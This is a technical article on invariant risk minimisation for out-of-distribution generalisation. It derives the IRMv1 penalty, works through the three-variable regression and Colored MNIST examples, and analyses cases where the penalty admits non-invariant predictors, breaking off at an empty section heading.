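# Approximating invariant risk minimisation: stable training, larger data and models, and the limits of the guarantee

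## Environments, invariant predictors and the IRM objective

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for training machine-learning models on data from several sources so that they use only the patterns common to all the sources, in the hope that those patterns will also hold in new ones. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method with the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can reach a low training error by relying on the background and then fail on a cow standing on a beach.

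A record of where each picture came from can help show which patterns are unreliable. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass is strong in both countries, but its strength differs, which suggests that it may not hold elsewhere. IRM keeps the sources separate, but standard practice is to pool and shuffle them, which discards this information. For example, the makers of MNIST, a popular set of handwritten digits, shuffled it so that the training and test sets held similar mixes of writers, and so lost the evidence of what stays the same from one writer to the next.

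### Environments and risk

An environment is one data source or condition, with its own distribution over inputs and labels. The setting comes from causal inference, where *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) assumed a separate sample from each environment $e$, with inputs $X^e$ and a target $Y^e$. The input distribution may change in any way between environments, but the distribution of the target given its causes stays the same.

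The risk of a predictor $f$ in environment $e$ is its expected loss there:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X^e), Y^e)\right]$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It pools the data from the training environments $\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ and minimises the average loss, which for samples of equal size amounts to minimising the sum of the $R^e(f)$. The quantity that matters for deployment is the out-of-distribution risk, the highest risk over all environments of interest:

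$$R^{OOD}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{all}} R^e(f)$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ contains the training environments and also unsampled ones, including hypothetical environments. Nobody can compute the maximum risk over this set from training data, so any method that tries to lower it must use a proxy.

IRM splits the predictor $f = w \circ \Phi$ into a representation $\Phi$, which maps an input to features, and a head $w$, which maps those features to a prediction. In a neural network, $\Phi$ is usually everything except the last layer.

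### A regression with one cause and one effect

Arjovsky and colleagues explain the idea with a small system of three variables, in which each variable takes its value from the right-hand side of its equation:

$$X_1 = \xi, \qquad Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta$$

The three noise terms are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. Both $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ have variance $\sigma^2$, while $\eta$ has variance 1.

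Here $X_1$ causes $Y$, which causes $X_2$. The task is to predict $Y$ from $X_1$, $X_2$ or both by least squares. The two training environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$.

Regressing on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 whatever the variance. Regressing on $X_2$ alone gives $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \tfrac{1}{2})$. The regression on both takes one more step. Given $X_1$, the difference $X_2 - X_1$ is a noisy measurement of $\varepsilon$, and the best linear estimate of $\varepsilon$ from it is $k(X_2 - X_1)$ with $k = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$. The prediction is then $(1-k)X_1 + kX_2$. With the two variances put in, the regressions look like this:

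| Inputs used | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 10$ | Coefficients, $\sigma^2 = 20$ | Mean squared error (10; 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 1 | 1 | 10; 20 |
| $X_2$ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952; 0.976 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909; 0.952 |

Only the predictor in the first row has the same coefficient in every environment. It also has by far the largest error, so ERM does not select it. Least squares on the pooled data gives $0.0625\,X_1 + 0.9375\,X_2$, with an error below 1 in both training environments.

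In an environment with $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, however, the pooled rule has an error of about 0.88, while the rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has an error of 0.1. $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ also allows any replacement of the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$, along with any noise variance for $Y$ up to a fixed ceiling. If $X_2$ is set to a million, the pooled rule is wrong by nearly a million. The rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$ is the only linear rule with a finite out-of-distribution risk, and it is also the causal one. Here $X_2$ is a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label changes between environments.

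Some obvious alternatives to ERM do no better here. The environment with $\sigma^2 = 20$ is always the harder of the two, so minimising the worst training risk instead of the average gives the same predictor as regression on that environment alone, with a weight of 0.952 on $X_2$. Domain adaptation, in the form that Arjovsky and colleagues consider, selects features with the same distribution in every environment, which excludes $X_1$ because its variance doubles. The procedure of Peters and colleagues requires the regression errors to have the same distribution in every environment, which rules out the regression on $X_1$ because its error variance also doubles.

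### What makes a predictor invariant

What does stay fixed in the example is the best way to use $X_1$. Arjovsky and colleagues turn this into a definition. A representation $\Phi$ elicits an invariant predictor across a set of environments if a single head $w$ is optimal on it in all of them:

$$w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \quad \text{for every } e$$

The competition is between all possible heads, linear or not. For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification) the definition is equivalent to a statement about averages: the expected label given the representation is the same in every environment,

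$$\mathbb{E}[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = \mathbb{E}[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h],$$

for every value $h$ that occurs in both $e$ and $e'$.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives the proof. At each value $h$, the head outputs one number. Under squared loss, the best number in environment $e$ is the mean label there, so the same output can be optimal in two environments exactly when their means at $h$ are equal. For a binary label under cross-entropy, the best output is the log-odds of the label. The log-odds and the mean determine each other, so the same argument applies. If two environments have no value of $h$ in common, the condition holds trivially.

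In the three-variable example, $\Phi = X_1$ is invariant because the mean of $Y$ given $X_1 = h$ is $h$ in both environments. $\Phi = X_2$ is not, because the mean of $Y$ given $X_2 = h$ is $0.952h$ in one environment and $0.976h$ in the other. A representation that maps every input to zero is also invariant, since the mean of $Y$ is zero in both environments. It carries no information about $Y$, however, so invariance alone does not guarantee a useful predictor.

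Some later work, such as *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Toyota and Fukumizu, 2023), requires the whole distribution of the label given the representation to match across environments. This stricter condition changes nothing for a binary label, because the mean determines the distribution, but it can matter a good deal for regression. In the example above, even $X_1$ fails it, because the spread of $Y$ around $X_1$ differs between the environments.

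### The two-level problem

The exact IRM problem combines the demand for invariance with the demand for accuracy:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi)$$
$$\text{subject to } \; R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \; \text{ for every head } v \text{ and every training environment } e$$

The first line minimises the total risk over the training environments, as ERM does. The second line allows a representation and head only if no other head on that representation would have a lower risk in any one of the training environments. The predictors that satisfy this constraint make up the feasible set.

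With linear representations in the three-variable example, the feasible set contains only two predictors, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = 0$. Their total training risks are 30 and 60, so IRM selects $\hat{Y} = X_1$. The pooled ERM rule has a total training risk of 1.875, so training error alone would favour it. The IRM predictor has sixteen times that risk, but changes to $X_2$ do not affect it.

This objective is hard to compute because the second line requires a separate minimisation for each environment, inside the outer minimisation over $\Phi$ and $w$. Checking whether a representation is admissible means finding the best head for it in every environment, and any change to the representation means doing this again. A deep network's representation changes at each training step, so this takes a lot of computation. The outer problem is also non-convex, as Lopez-Paz (2026), who helped devise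 the method, notes when restating it in *Against All Likelihood*.

### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM known is Colored MNIST, a classification task that Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST digits. They constructed each example in three steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
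3. Choose a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, but swap it with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

The digit therefore agrees with the final label 75% of the time in every environment. The colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time at test. A classifier that used only colour would average 85% accuracy in training and drop to 10% at test. One that recognised every digit and ignored colour would get 75% in both, the highest accuracy an invariant predictor can reach.

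Kamath and colleagues reduce the task to two bits, one for the digit group and one for the colour, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Under squared loss, ERM on the two training environments predicts $0.89$ when both bits are $+1$, and $-0.31$ when the digit bit is $+1$ and the colour bit is $-1$. The sign of its prediction always matches the colour bit, so it is wrong 90% of the time at test. Exact IRM predicts $0.5$ or $-0.5$ according to the digit bit and ignores the colour. With the loss defined as half the squared error, the test loss is 0.985 for ERM, 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for always predicting zero.

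Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on the images themselves and reported accuracy over ten runs. Their IRM results come from IRMv1, a trainable version of the method. The greyscale row gives results for an oracle, an ERM network whose inputs contain no colour.

| Training method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
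| IRMv1 | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

The ERM network behaved much as the two-bit version predicts. Its training accuracy was slightly above the 85% achievable from colour alone, probably because it also fitted some of the noise in individual training labels. IRMv1's accuracy was almost 17 points lower than ERM's in training but almost 50 points higher at test. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the oracle beats IRMv1 "only slightly", which understates a gap of six points. They also chose IRMv1's settings partly by test accuracy, as Kamath and colleagues point out. Still, the result showed that two environments with slightly different colour statistics could be enough to make a network rely less on colour. It did not settle whether IRM beats ERM in general, and Lopez-Paz now describes the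 empirical evidence that it does as "limited".

### Two claims in one guarantee

The networks in that table were trained with IRMv1, which approximates the two-level problem by replacing the inner optimisation with a penalty added to the training risk. The penalty is a weighted squared gradient, meant to be small when the head is close to optimal in each environment. Because IRMv1 is an approximation, "the guarantee" of IRM covers two separate claims.

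One claim is that training produces a predictor that satisfies the invariance constraint on the training environments. On Colored MNIST this was only roughly true. Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the probability of label 1 against the network's output for each environment. The IRMv1 curves were closer together than the ERM curves but diverged at the extremes, where there were few examples. They suspected that the small samples caused this.

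The other claim is that a predictor that satisfies the constraint on the training environments also satisfies it on unseen ones. Toyota and Fukumizu prove that an exact solution of their version of the IRM problem minimises out-of-distribution risk under certain conditions. They explicitly leave aside whether IRMv1 finds such a solution. One condition is that the representations invariant across the training environments are exactly those invariant across all environments, which data from the training environments cannot confirm. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, makes the same point about the older causal procedure, which tests invariance only on the environments in the data. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a paper on text classification, states that IRM's success relies on the assumption that the spurious correlations vary across the training environments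 while the useful ones stay fixed.

The three-variable example shows how the second claim can fail while the first holds. If both training environments had $\sigma^2 = 10$, the regression on both inputs, with coefficients 0.091 and 0.909, would be optimal in each. It would satisfy the constraint exactly and have a far lower training risk than $\hat{Y} = X_1$, so exact IRM would choose it. Its out-of-distribution risk would be infinite.

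## From the two-level problem to a single trainable penalty

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* describes the exact IRM problem as intractable and IRMv1 as its usual replacement. Arjovsky and colleagues derived IRMv1 from the exact problem in several steps. Most of these steps lose nothing if the head is linear, but a few weaken the invariance requirement.

### What makes the exact problem hard to train

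Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, and in the exact problem even a very small step can break the constraint. Take the representation $\Phi(X) = (X_1, cX_2)$, where $c$ controls how much of the spurious feature $X_2$ reaches the head. With $c = 0$, a weight of 1 on $X_1$ is optimal in both training environments. With any other $c$, each environment has exactly one optimal linear head:

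$$\left(0.091,\; \frac{0.909}{c}\right) \text{ for } \sigma^2 = 10, \qquad \left(0.048,\; \frac{0.952}{c}\right) \text{ for } \sigma^2 = 20$$

These heads differ, so no single head is optimal in both environments, and $c = 0.001$ violates the constraint just as $c = 1$ does. A small positive weight on $X_2$ also lowers the error in both environments, so minimising the training risk leads away from satisfying the constraint. An algorithm would therefore have to repeat the inner optimisation after each step and also search for a representation for which one head is optimal in every environment.

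Invariance is possible even when each environment has only one optimal head. On $\Phi = X_1$, for example, each environment has a single optimal linear head, equal to 1 in both. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore go too far in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* when they write that invariance requires more than one optimal head per environment, a condition that makes two-level problems much harder. For most representations, though, unique heads do differ between environments, as they do for every non-zero $c$.

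The feasible set is also a problem because it is neither convex nor connected. The example has only two feasible linear predictors, $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = 0$, so no path inside the set joins them. Their average, $\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1$, is not feasible because doubling it lowers the risk in both environments.

For some losses, the inner problem has no solution. Kamath and colleagues give the example of the logistic loss on data that the representation separates perfectly. Scaling up a head that separates the data always lowers the loss, so no finite head minimises it. They revise the definition to require a head that comes within any chosen distance of the lowest possible risk.

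### From a constraint to a penalty

Arjovsky and colleagues begin by dropping the constraint and charging for violations instead:

$$L(\Phi, w) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{D}(w, \Phi, e)$$

The function $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far the head $w$ is from optimal in environment $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the training risk. $\mathbb{D}$ must be differentiable in both $\Phi$ and $w$ for gradient training.

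To find a suitable $\mathbb{D}$, they consider a linear head with squared loss, on top of any representation. The best head in environment $e$ then has a formula, which comes from the normal equations of least squares:

$$w^e_\Phi = \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]^{-1} \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right]$$

An obvious penalty is the squared distance between the head in use and this best head, $\mathbb{D}_{dist} = \|w - w^e_\Phi\|^2$. To see how it behaves, take $\Phi(X) = (X_1, cX_2)$ again and set the head to $w = (1, 0)$. The prediction is then $X_1$ whatever the value of $c$, so the risk does not depend on $c$ and only the penalty can move it. For $c \neq 0$ the best head is

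$$w^e_\Phi = \left(\frac{1}{\sigma^2+1},\; \frac{\sigma^2}{(\sigma^2+1)\,c}\right),$$

and its squared distance from $(1, 0)$ is

$$\mathbb{D}_{dist} = \left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

At $c = 0$ the head $(1,0)$ is optimal, so its distance to the nearest optimal head is zero. When $c$ is tiny but nonzero, the distance is very large, because the best head needs a very large second coefficient to compensate for the small $c$.

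The alternative avoids the matrix inverse and measures how badly $w$ violates the normal equations:

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin} = \left\|\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right]w - \mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)Y^e\right]\right\|^2$$

In the example the vector inside the norm is $(0, -c\sigma^2)$, which gives $\mathbb{D}_{lin} = c^2\sigma^4$. For $\sigma^2 = 10$ the penalties compare as follows:

| $c$ | $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ | $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ |
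|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.13 | 25 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |

Gradient descent on $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ from $c = 1$ keeps increasing $c$ and so moves away from the invariant solution. The same descent on $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ reduces $c$ to zero.

Arjovsky and colleagues also write that $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ approaches zero as $c$ tends to infinity, a claim that Arjovsky repeats in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021). This is inconsistent with the formula. The $1/c^2$ term vanishes, but the first coefficient of the best head stays at $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ instead of 1, so the penalty tends to about 0.83 for $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.91 for $\sigma^2 = 20$. Their case against $\mathbb{D}_{dist}$ still holds, because its slope points away from $c = 0$ with either limit. They also report that strong regularisation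 of the least-squares fit does not fix the problem.

The advantage of $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ is clearer in another form. When the inverse exists,

$$\mathbb{D}_{lin} = \left\|\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(X^e)\Phi(X^e)^\top\right](w - w^e_\Phi)\right\|^2,$$

which is the same difference between heads, but weighted by the size of the features. A large error in the coefficient of a feature that hardly varies has little effect on predictions, and here it has little effect on the penalty. $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ is zero exactly when $w$ is an optimal linear head, and it is a polynomial in $\Phi$ and $w$, so it has no jumps. It is still not convex in general.

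### Fixing the head

When $\Phi$ and $w$ are trained together, rescaling them can shrink the penalty $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ without changing the predictions. Multiplying every feature by $\gamma$ and dividing every head weight by $\gamma$ multiplies $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ by $\gamma^2$.

With the raw inputs as features, the pooled ERM rule from the example, $0.0625X_1 + 0.9375X_2$, has a penalty of about 0.098 in each environment. Dividing the features by 100 and multiplying the head by 100 cuts the penalty to about 0.00001, although the rule relies on $X_2$ as much as before.

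Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing the head. For any invertible map $\Psi$, the same predictor has a second description:

$$w \circ \Phi = (w \circ \Psi^{-1}) \circ (\Psi \circ \Phi)$$

If the head is linear and non-zero, a suitable $\Psi$ turns it into any other non-zero vector $\tilde{w}$. The new head is optimal on the new representation whenever the old head was optimal on the old one. We can therefore fix $\tilde{w}$ and train only $\Phi$ to find a representation on which $\tilde{w}$ is optimal in every environment. Shrinking the features now shrinks the predictions too, because the fixed head cannot grow to compensate.

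### Why the number 1 is enough

One permissible choice is $\tilde{w} = (1, 0, \dots, 0)$. With that head, the prediction depends only on the first component of the representation, so the other components seem unnecessary. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that they are unnecessary for linear predictors.

Let the representation be a matrix $\Phi$, so that the whole predictor is a coefficient vector $v = \Phi^\top w$, and let each risk $R^e$ be convex and differentiable in $v$. The theorem states that $v$ has a decomposition with $w$ optimal in every environment if and only if

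$$v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0 \quad \text{for every } e.$$

The proof is short in both directions:

1. Suppose $w$ is optimal on $\Phi$ in every environment. Then the gradient of each risk with respect to $w$ is zero, which means $\Phi\,\nabla R^e(v) = 0$. Multiplying by $w^\top$ gives $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$.
2. Suppose the orthogonality condition holds. Take the one-row matrix $\Phi = v^\top$ and the head $w = 1$, which together give back $v$. The gradient with respect to the head is $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$, which is zero in every environment. Because the risks are convex, a zero gradient means that $w = 1$ is optimal.

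The quantity $v^\top \nabla R^e(v)$ is the rate at which the risk changes as all the coefficients in $v$ grow by the same proportion. The condition therefore means that scaling every prediction slightly up or down by a common factor would not reduce the risk in any environment. This can be tested with a head fixed at 1, which Arjovsky and colleagues call a "dummy" classifier.

Kamath and colleagues extend the result to nonlinear representations with a single output. They show that linear heads of any dimension allow exactly the same predictors as scalar IRM, which restricts the head to one number. They also show that every predictor that satisfies the exact IRM constraint satisfies the scalar one, because a head that is optimal among all possible heads is also optimal among its own multiples. However, some predictors that are not invariant also satisfy the scalar constraint, and so have a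 penalty of zero.

### The IRMv1 objective

For squared loss, the gradient of the risk with respect to a linear head is twice the violation of the normal equations. $\mathbb{D}_{lin}$ is thus a squared gradient, up to a constant factor, and the same expression makes sense for other losses. This gives IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left(\frac{d}{dw} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

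*Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (Alesiani, Yu and Niepert, 2023) gives a shorter derivation of IRMv1. It replaces each inner minimisation with the condition that the gradient $\nabla_w R^e$ is zero, which gives a problem with equality constraints. Restricting the head to a single number and replacing the constraints with a penalty then gives IRMv1.

For any differentiable loss the derivative is the expected product of the prediction and the slope of the loss at that prediction, as *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) sets out. For squared loss, the penalty in environment $e$ is

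$$4\left(\mathbb{E}\left[(\Phi(X^e) - Y^e)\,\Phi(X^e)\right]\right)^2,$$

and for the logistic loss with labels $-1$ and $+1$ it is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{Y^e\,\Phi(X^e)}{1 + e^{Y^e\Phi(X^e)}}\right]\right)^2.$$

*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (2023) uses the unhalved squared loss, so the derivative has a factor of 2 and the penalty has a factor of 4. Kamath and colleagues define the loss as half the squared error, which removes both factors. Halving the loss divides the risk by two but the penalty by four, so the same $\lambda$ has half the effect, and $\lambda$ values from different papers are not directly comparable.

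The steps from the exact problem to this objective differ in what they preserve:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Allow only linear heads | Relaxation |
| Replace the constraint with a penalty of finite weight | Relaxation |
| Measure violation of the normal equations instead of distance | Exact for linear heads: both are zero for the same heads |
| Write that violation as a gradient | Exact for squared loss, up to a constant factor |
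| Use the gradient for another convex loss | Exact for linear heads: zero gradient means optimal |
| Fix the head | Exact for linear heads |
| Reduce the head to the number 1 | Exact for linear heads with one output, a relaxation with several |

Restricting the head to linear functions removes most of the invariance test. Under exact IRM, no change to the head, linear or not, may lower the risk in any environment. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* expresses this as a condition on every small change to the output. IRMv1 applies the condition only to changes proportional to the output.

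When a model has several outputs, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply them all by the same number. For a classifier with ten classes, a linear head on the outputs has 100 weights, and the head is optimal only if the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight is zero. The IRMv1 penalty depends only on the sum of the ten diagonal derivatives, so the theorem about single-output predictors does not cover this case.

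Papers also use the name IRMv1 for different things. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* uses it for both the hard constraint and the penalty, while *Moment Alignment* (2025) uses it for a penalty on the gradient with respect to the whole head.

### What the penalty costs, and the variant with a full head

The number 1 makes the penalty cheap. Let $f_i$ be the network's output for example $i$ in an environment with $n$ examples, and let $\ell'$ and $\ell''$ be the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output. The derivative inside the penalty is

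$$G_e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell'(f_i)\,f_i,$$

which needs nothing beyond the outputs that ERM already computes. The effect of the penalty on each output is

$$\frac{\partial\, (\lambda G_e^2)}{\partial f_i} = \frac{2\lambda G_e}{n}\left(\ell'(f_i) + \ell''(f_i)\,f_i\right).$$

Training can add this number to the usual derivative at the output and then run one ordinary backward pass through the network. The only second derivative is that of the loss function, which for squared loss is the constant 2. (On minibatches the square of $G_e$ is a biased estimate, for which Arjovsky and colleagues suggest a correction.)

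IRMv0, which Zhang and colleagues introduced as a generalisation of IRMv1, puts the whole head back:

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi} \; \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_w R^e(w \circ \Phi)\right\|^2$$

The penalty now contains a vector with one entry for each head weight. Training on it requires the derivatives of that vector with respect to both $w$ and $\Phi$, which are second derivatives of the risk. Automatic differentiation can compute the required products without storing a full matrix of second derivatives, but it has to differentiate through the head twice. This adds little computation for a single linear layer but more for a head with several layers, where a zero gradient also no longer guarantees that the head is optimal.

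IRMv0 also reopens the rescaling loophole, because it trains $w$ and $\Phi$ together. Shrinking the features and enlarging the head reduces the penalty without changing the predictions. Weight decay on the head can limit this by discouraging large weights, but the objective does not prevent it.

With a linear head and a single output, IRMv0 cannot exclude any predictor that scalar IRM allows, so there is little reason to expect better results from it. Its extra derivatives brought no consistent gain when Zhang and colleagues compared it with IRMv1. On Colored MNIST, they averaged accuracy over 19 test environments with different colour statistics. When each step used the full training set of 50,000 images, IRMv1 reached 67.1% and IRMv0 65.4%. With batches of about 1,000 images, both reached about 68.4%, and IRMv0 had the smaller accuracy gap between its best and worst test environments (1.3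 points against 2.0). On two harder image tasks of the same kind, with an 18-layer network, IRMv1 was ahead by 2.0 and 1.4 points.

### Ellipsoids, the zero solution and the starting point

For linear predictors with squared loss, the condition $v^\top \nabla R^e(v) = 0$ is a quadratic equation in the coefficients, and its solutions form an ellipsoid. Each environment has its own ellipsoid, and scalar IRM allows only points that lie on all of them. Every ellipsoid passes through $v = 0$ and the least-squares solution for its environment, and its centre is halfway between them. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the ellipsoids are spheres, which follows from the formula in *Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance*.

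In the three-variable example, the equation for an environment with noise variance $\sigma^2$ is

$$\sigma^2\left(v_1^2 + 2v_1v_2 + 2v_2^2 - v_1 - 2v_2\right) + v_2^2 = 0.$$

Two different values of $\sigma^2$ can satisfy it only if the bracket and $v_2^2$ are both zero. So $v_2 = 0$ and $v_1$ is either 0 or 1, which gives the same two feasible predictors as before.

The two ellipses touch at these points without crossing. A narrow gap runs between the points of contact, where a predictor violates both conditions only slightly. Near the invariant solution, the penalty in this gap grows with the fourth power of the weight on $X_2$, while the training risk falls in proportion to that weight. Any finite $\lambda$ therefore leaves some weight on $X_2$. For squared loss without a factor of 1/2 and $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective is near $v = (0.98,\, 0.115)$. Raising $\lambda$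 to 100,000 reduces the spurious weight only to about 0.055.

The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a version of this example uses that larger value by giving the risk a weight of 0.00001. It also starts every coefficient at 1, well away from zero. Arjovsky and colleagues note that training is sensitive to initialisation because the intersection of the ellipsoids can split into separate pieces, one of which contains the zero solution.

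The two-environment example has this problem. With $\lambda = 10{,}000$ and very small steps, gradient descent from the pooled ERM coefficients, $(0.0625,\, 0.9375)$, follows the gap to the minimum near $(0.98,\, 0.115)$. From $(-1, 1)$, it follows the gap the other way and stops near $(-0.11,\, 0.06)$. The total risk there is 59.8, only slightly below the 60 of a predictor that always outputs zero.

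An even simpler case has one environment and no spurious feature. Let $Y = X$, let $X$ have variance 1, and let the predictor be $\beta X$. With the halved squared loss the IRMv1 objective is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\beta - 1)^2 + \lambda\,\beta^2(\beta-1)^2.$$

Both terms are zero at $\beta = 1$, but if $\lambda$ is greater than 4, there is another local minimum between 0 and 0.25. For $\lambda = 100$ it lies at about $\beta = 0.005$, and training that starts at $\beta = 0$ stops there, with a predictor whose output is almost zero. This happens because the penalty is zero at both $\beta = 0$ and $\beta = 1$ but positive in between, so a large $\lambda$ creates a barrier between them.

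*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) analyses a similar model in which the coefficient is a product of two trainable numbers, $\beta = w\theta$, as in a very small network. Near zero, the IRMv1 penalty's leading term is fourth order in $w$ and $\theta$, while the risk changes at second order. If both numbers start very small, the risk alone drives early training. The penalty's effect becomes comparable once $\beta$ reaches roughly the size of $1/\lambda$, which for a large $\lambda$ happens before the model has learned much.

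A common remedy is to start with a low penalty weight and raise it later, so that the network can learn to make useful predictions before the penalty becomes strong. Kamath and colleagues report that in the Colored MNIST experiments, $\lambda$ was 1 for the first 50 to 250 of 501 training steps and then rose to a value between 100 and 1,000,000. But if this early training is close to ERM, the network learns to rely on colour, and the penalty must later undo that reliance as well as prevent new reliance on spurious features.

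## Non-invariant predictors that pass the IRMv1 test

Every invariant predictor satisfies scalar IRM's constraint, but other predictors can satisfy it too. Kamath and colleagues found a very small example in which a predictor that uses the spurious feature satisfies the constraint, and scalar IRM selects it over the invariant one. They used exact probabilities instead of samples, so the failure would remain even with unlimited data.

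### The two-bit example

The problem is the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with less noise in the labels than in the original benchmark. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The digit bit $X_1$ disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment (the label noise). The colour bit $X_2$ disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment, 25% in the second and 90% at test (the colour noise). Given the label, the two bits err independently. The digit predicts the label better than colour does during training, which reverses their order in the original benchmark.

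The table gives each method's output for only two of the four possible inputs, because flipping both bits flips the sign of the output. The loss is half the squared error.

| Predictor | Output, both bits $+1$ | Output, digit $+1$ and colour $-1$ | Loss, colour noise 0.2 | Loss, colour noise 0.25 | Loss, colour noise 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
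| Scalar IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Kamath and colleagues report these losses. Their test loss for ERM seems to be a mistake, because the outputs in the table give about 0.30 at colour noise 0.9 and 0.28 at 0.8. The ranking is the same either way.

Exact IRM behaves as intended. Its training loss is slightly higher than ERM's, but its loss stays the same at test. Scalar IRM has a higher loss than ERM in both training environments and at test. It also relies more on colour, since changing the colour bit moves its output by 0.66, compared with 0.49 for ERM.

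### How a non-invariant predictor gets a penalty of zero

With this loss, and with the head fixed at 1, the scalar constraint requires $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ in each environment. At colour noise 0.2, both bits are right with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and both are wrong with probability $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$, so they agree 74% of the time. When they disagree, the digit is right with probability 0.18 and the colour with probability 0.08. The two sides of the constraint are then

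$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] = 0.74 \times 0.9557^2 + 0.26 \times 0.2943^2 \approx 0.698,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi Y] = 0.9557\,(0.72 - 0.02) + 0.2943\,(0.18 - 0.08) \approx 0.698.$$

At colour noise 0.25 the same calculation gives 0.665 on both sides. The penalty is therefore zero in both environments.

Exact invariance asks for something else, namely that the mean label for a given output should be the same everywhere. It is not:

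| Colour noise | Bits agree | $\mathbb{E}[\Phi^2] = \mathbb{E}[\Phi Y]$ | Mean label when the output is 0.9557 | Mean label when the output is 0.2943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (training) | 74% | 0.698 | 0.946 | 0.385 |
| 0.25 (training) | 70% | 0.665 | 0.929 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 (test) | 18% | 0.235 | 0 | 0.976 |

The penalty does not detect this because it sums errors of opposite sign, which cancel. In the first environment, the stronger output is 0.010 too high and the weaker one is 0.090 too low. Weighted by how often each output occurs and by its size, these errors contribute $+0.0069$ and $-0.0069$ to the derivative. Scaling every output up slightly would increase the loss from the stronger output by as much as it reduced the loss from the weaker one, and scaling is the only change a scalar head can make. A more flexible head would move the weaker output to 0.385 in one environment and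 to 0.5 in the other, so no single head would be optimal in both.

More troublingly, the last row of the table shows that the penalty is also zero in the test environment, even though the stronger output now carries no information about the label and the label is almost always $+1$ for the weaker one. Measuring the penalty on data from the test environment would therefore not reveal that this predictor is not invariant.

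### Why more environments of the same kind do not help

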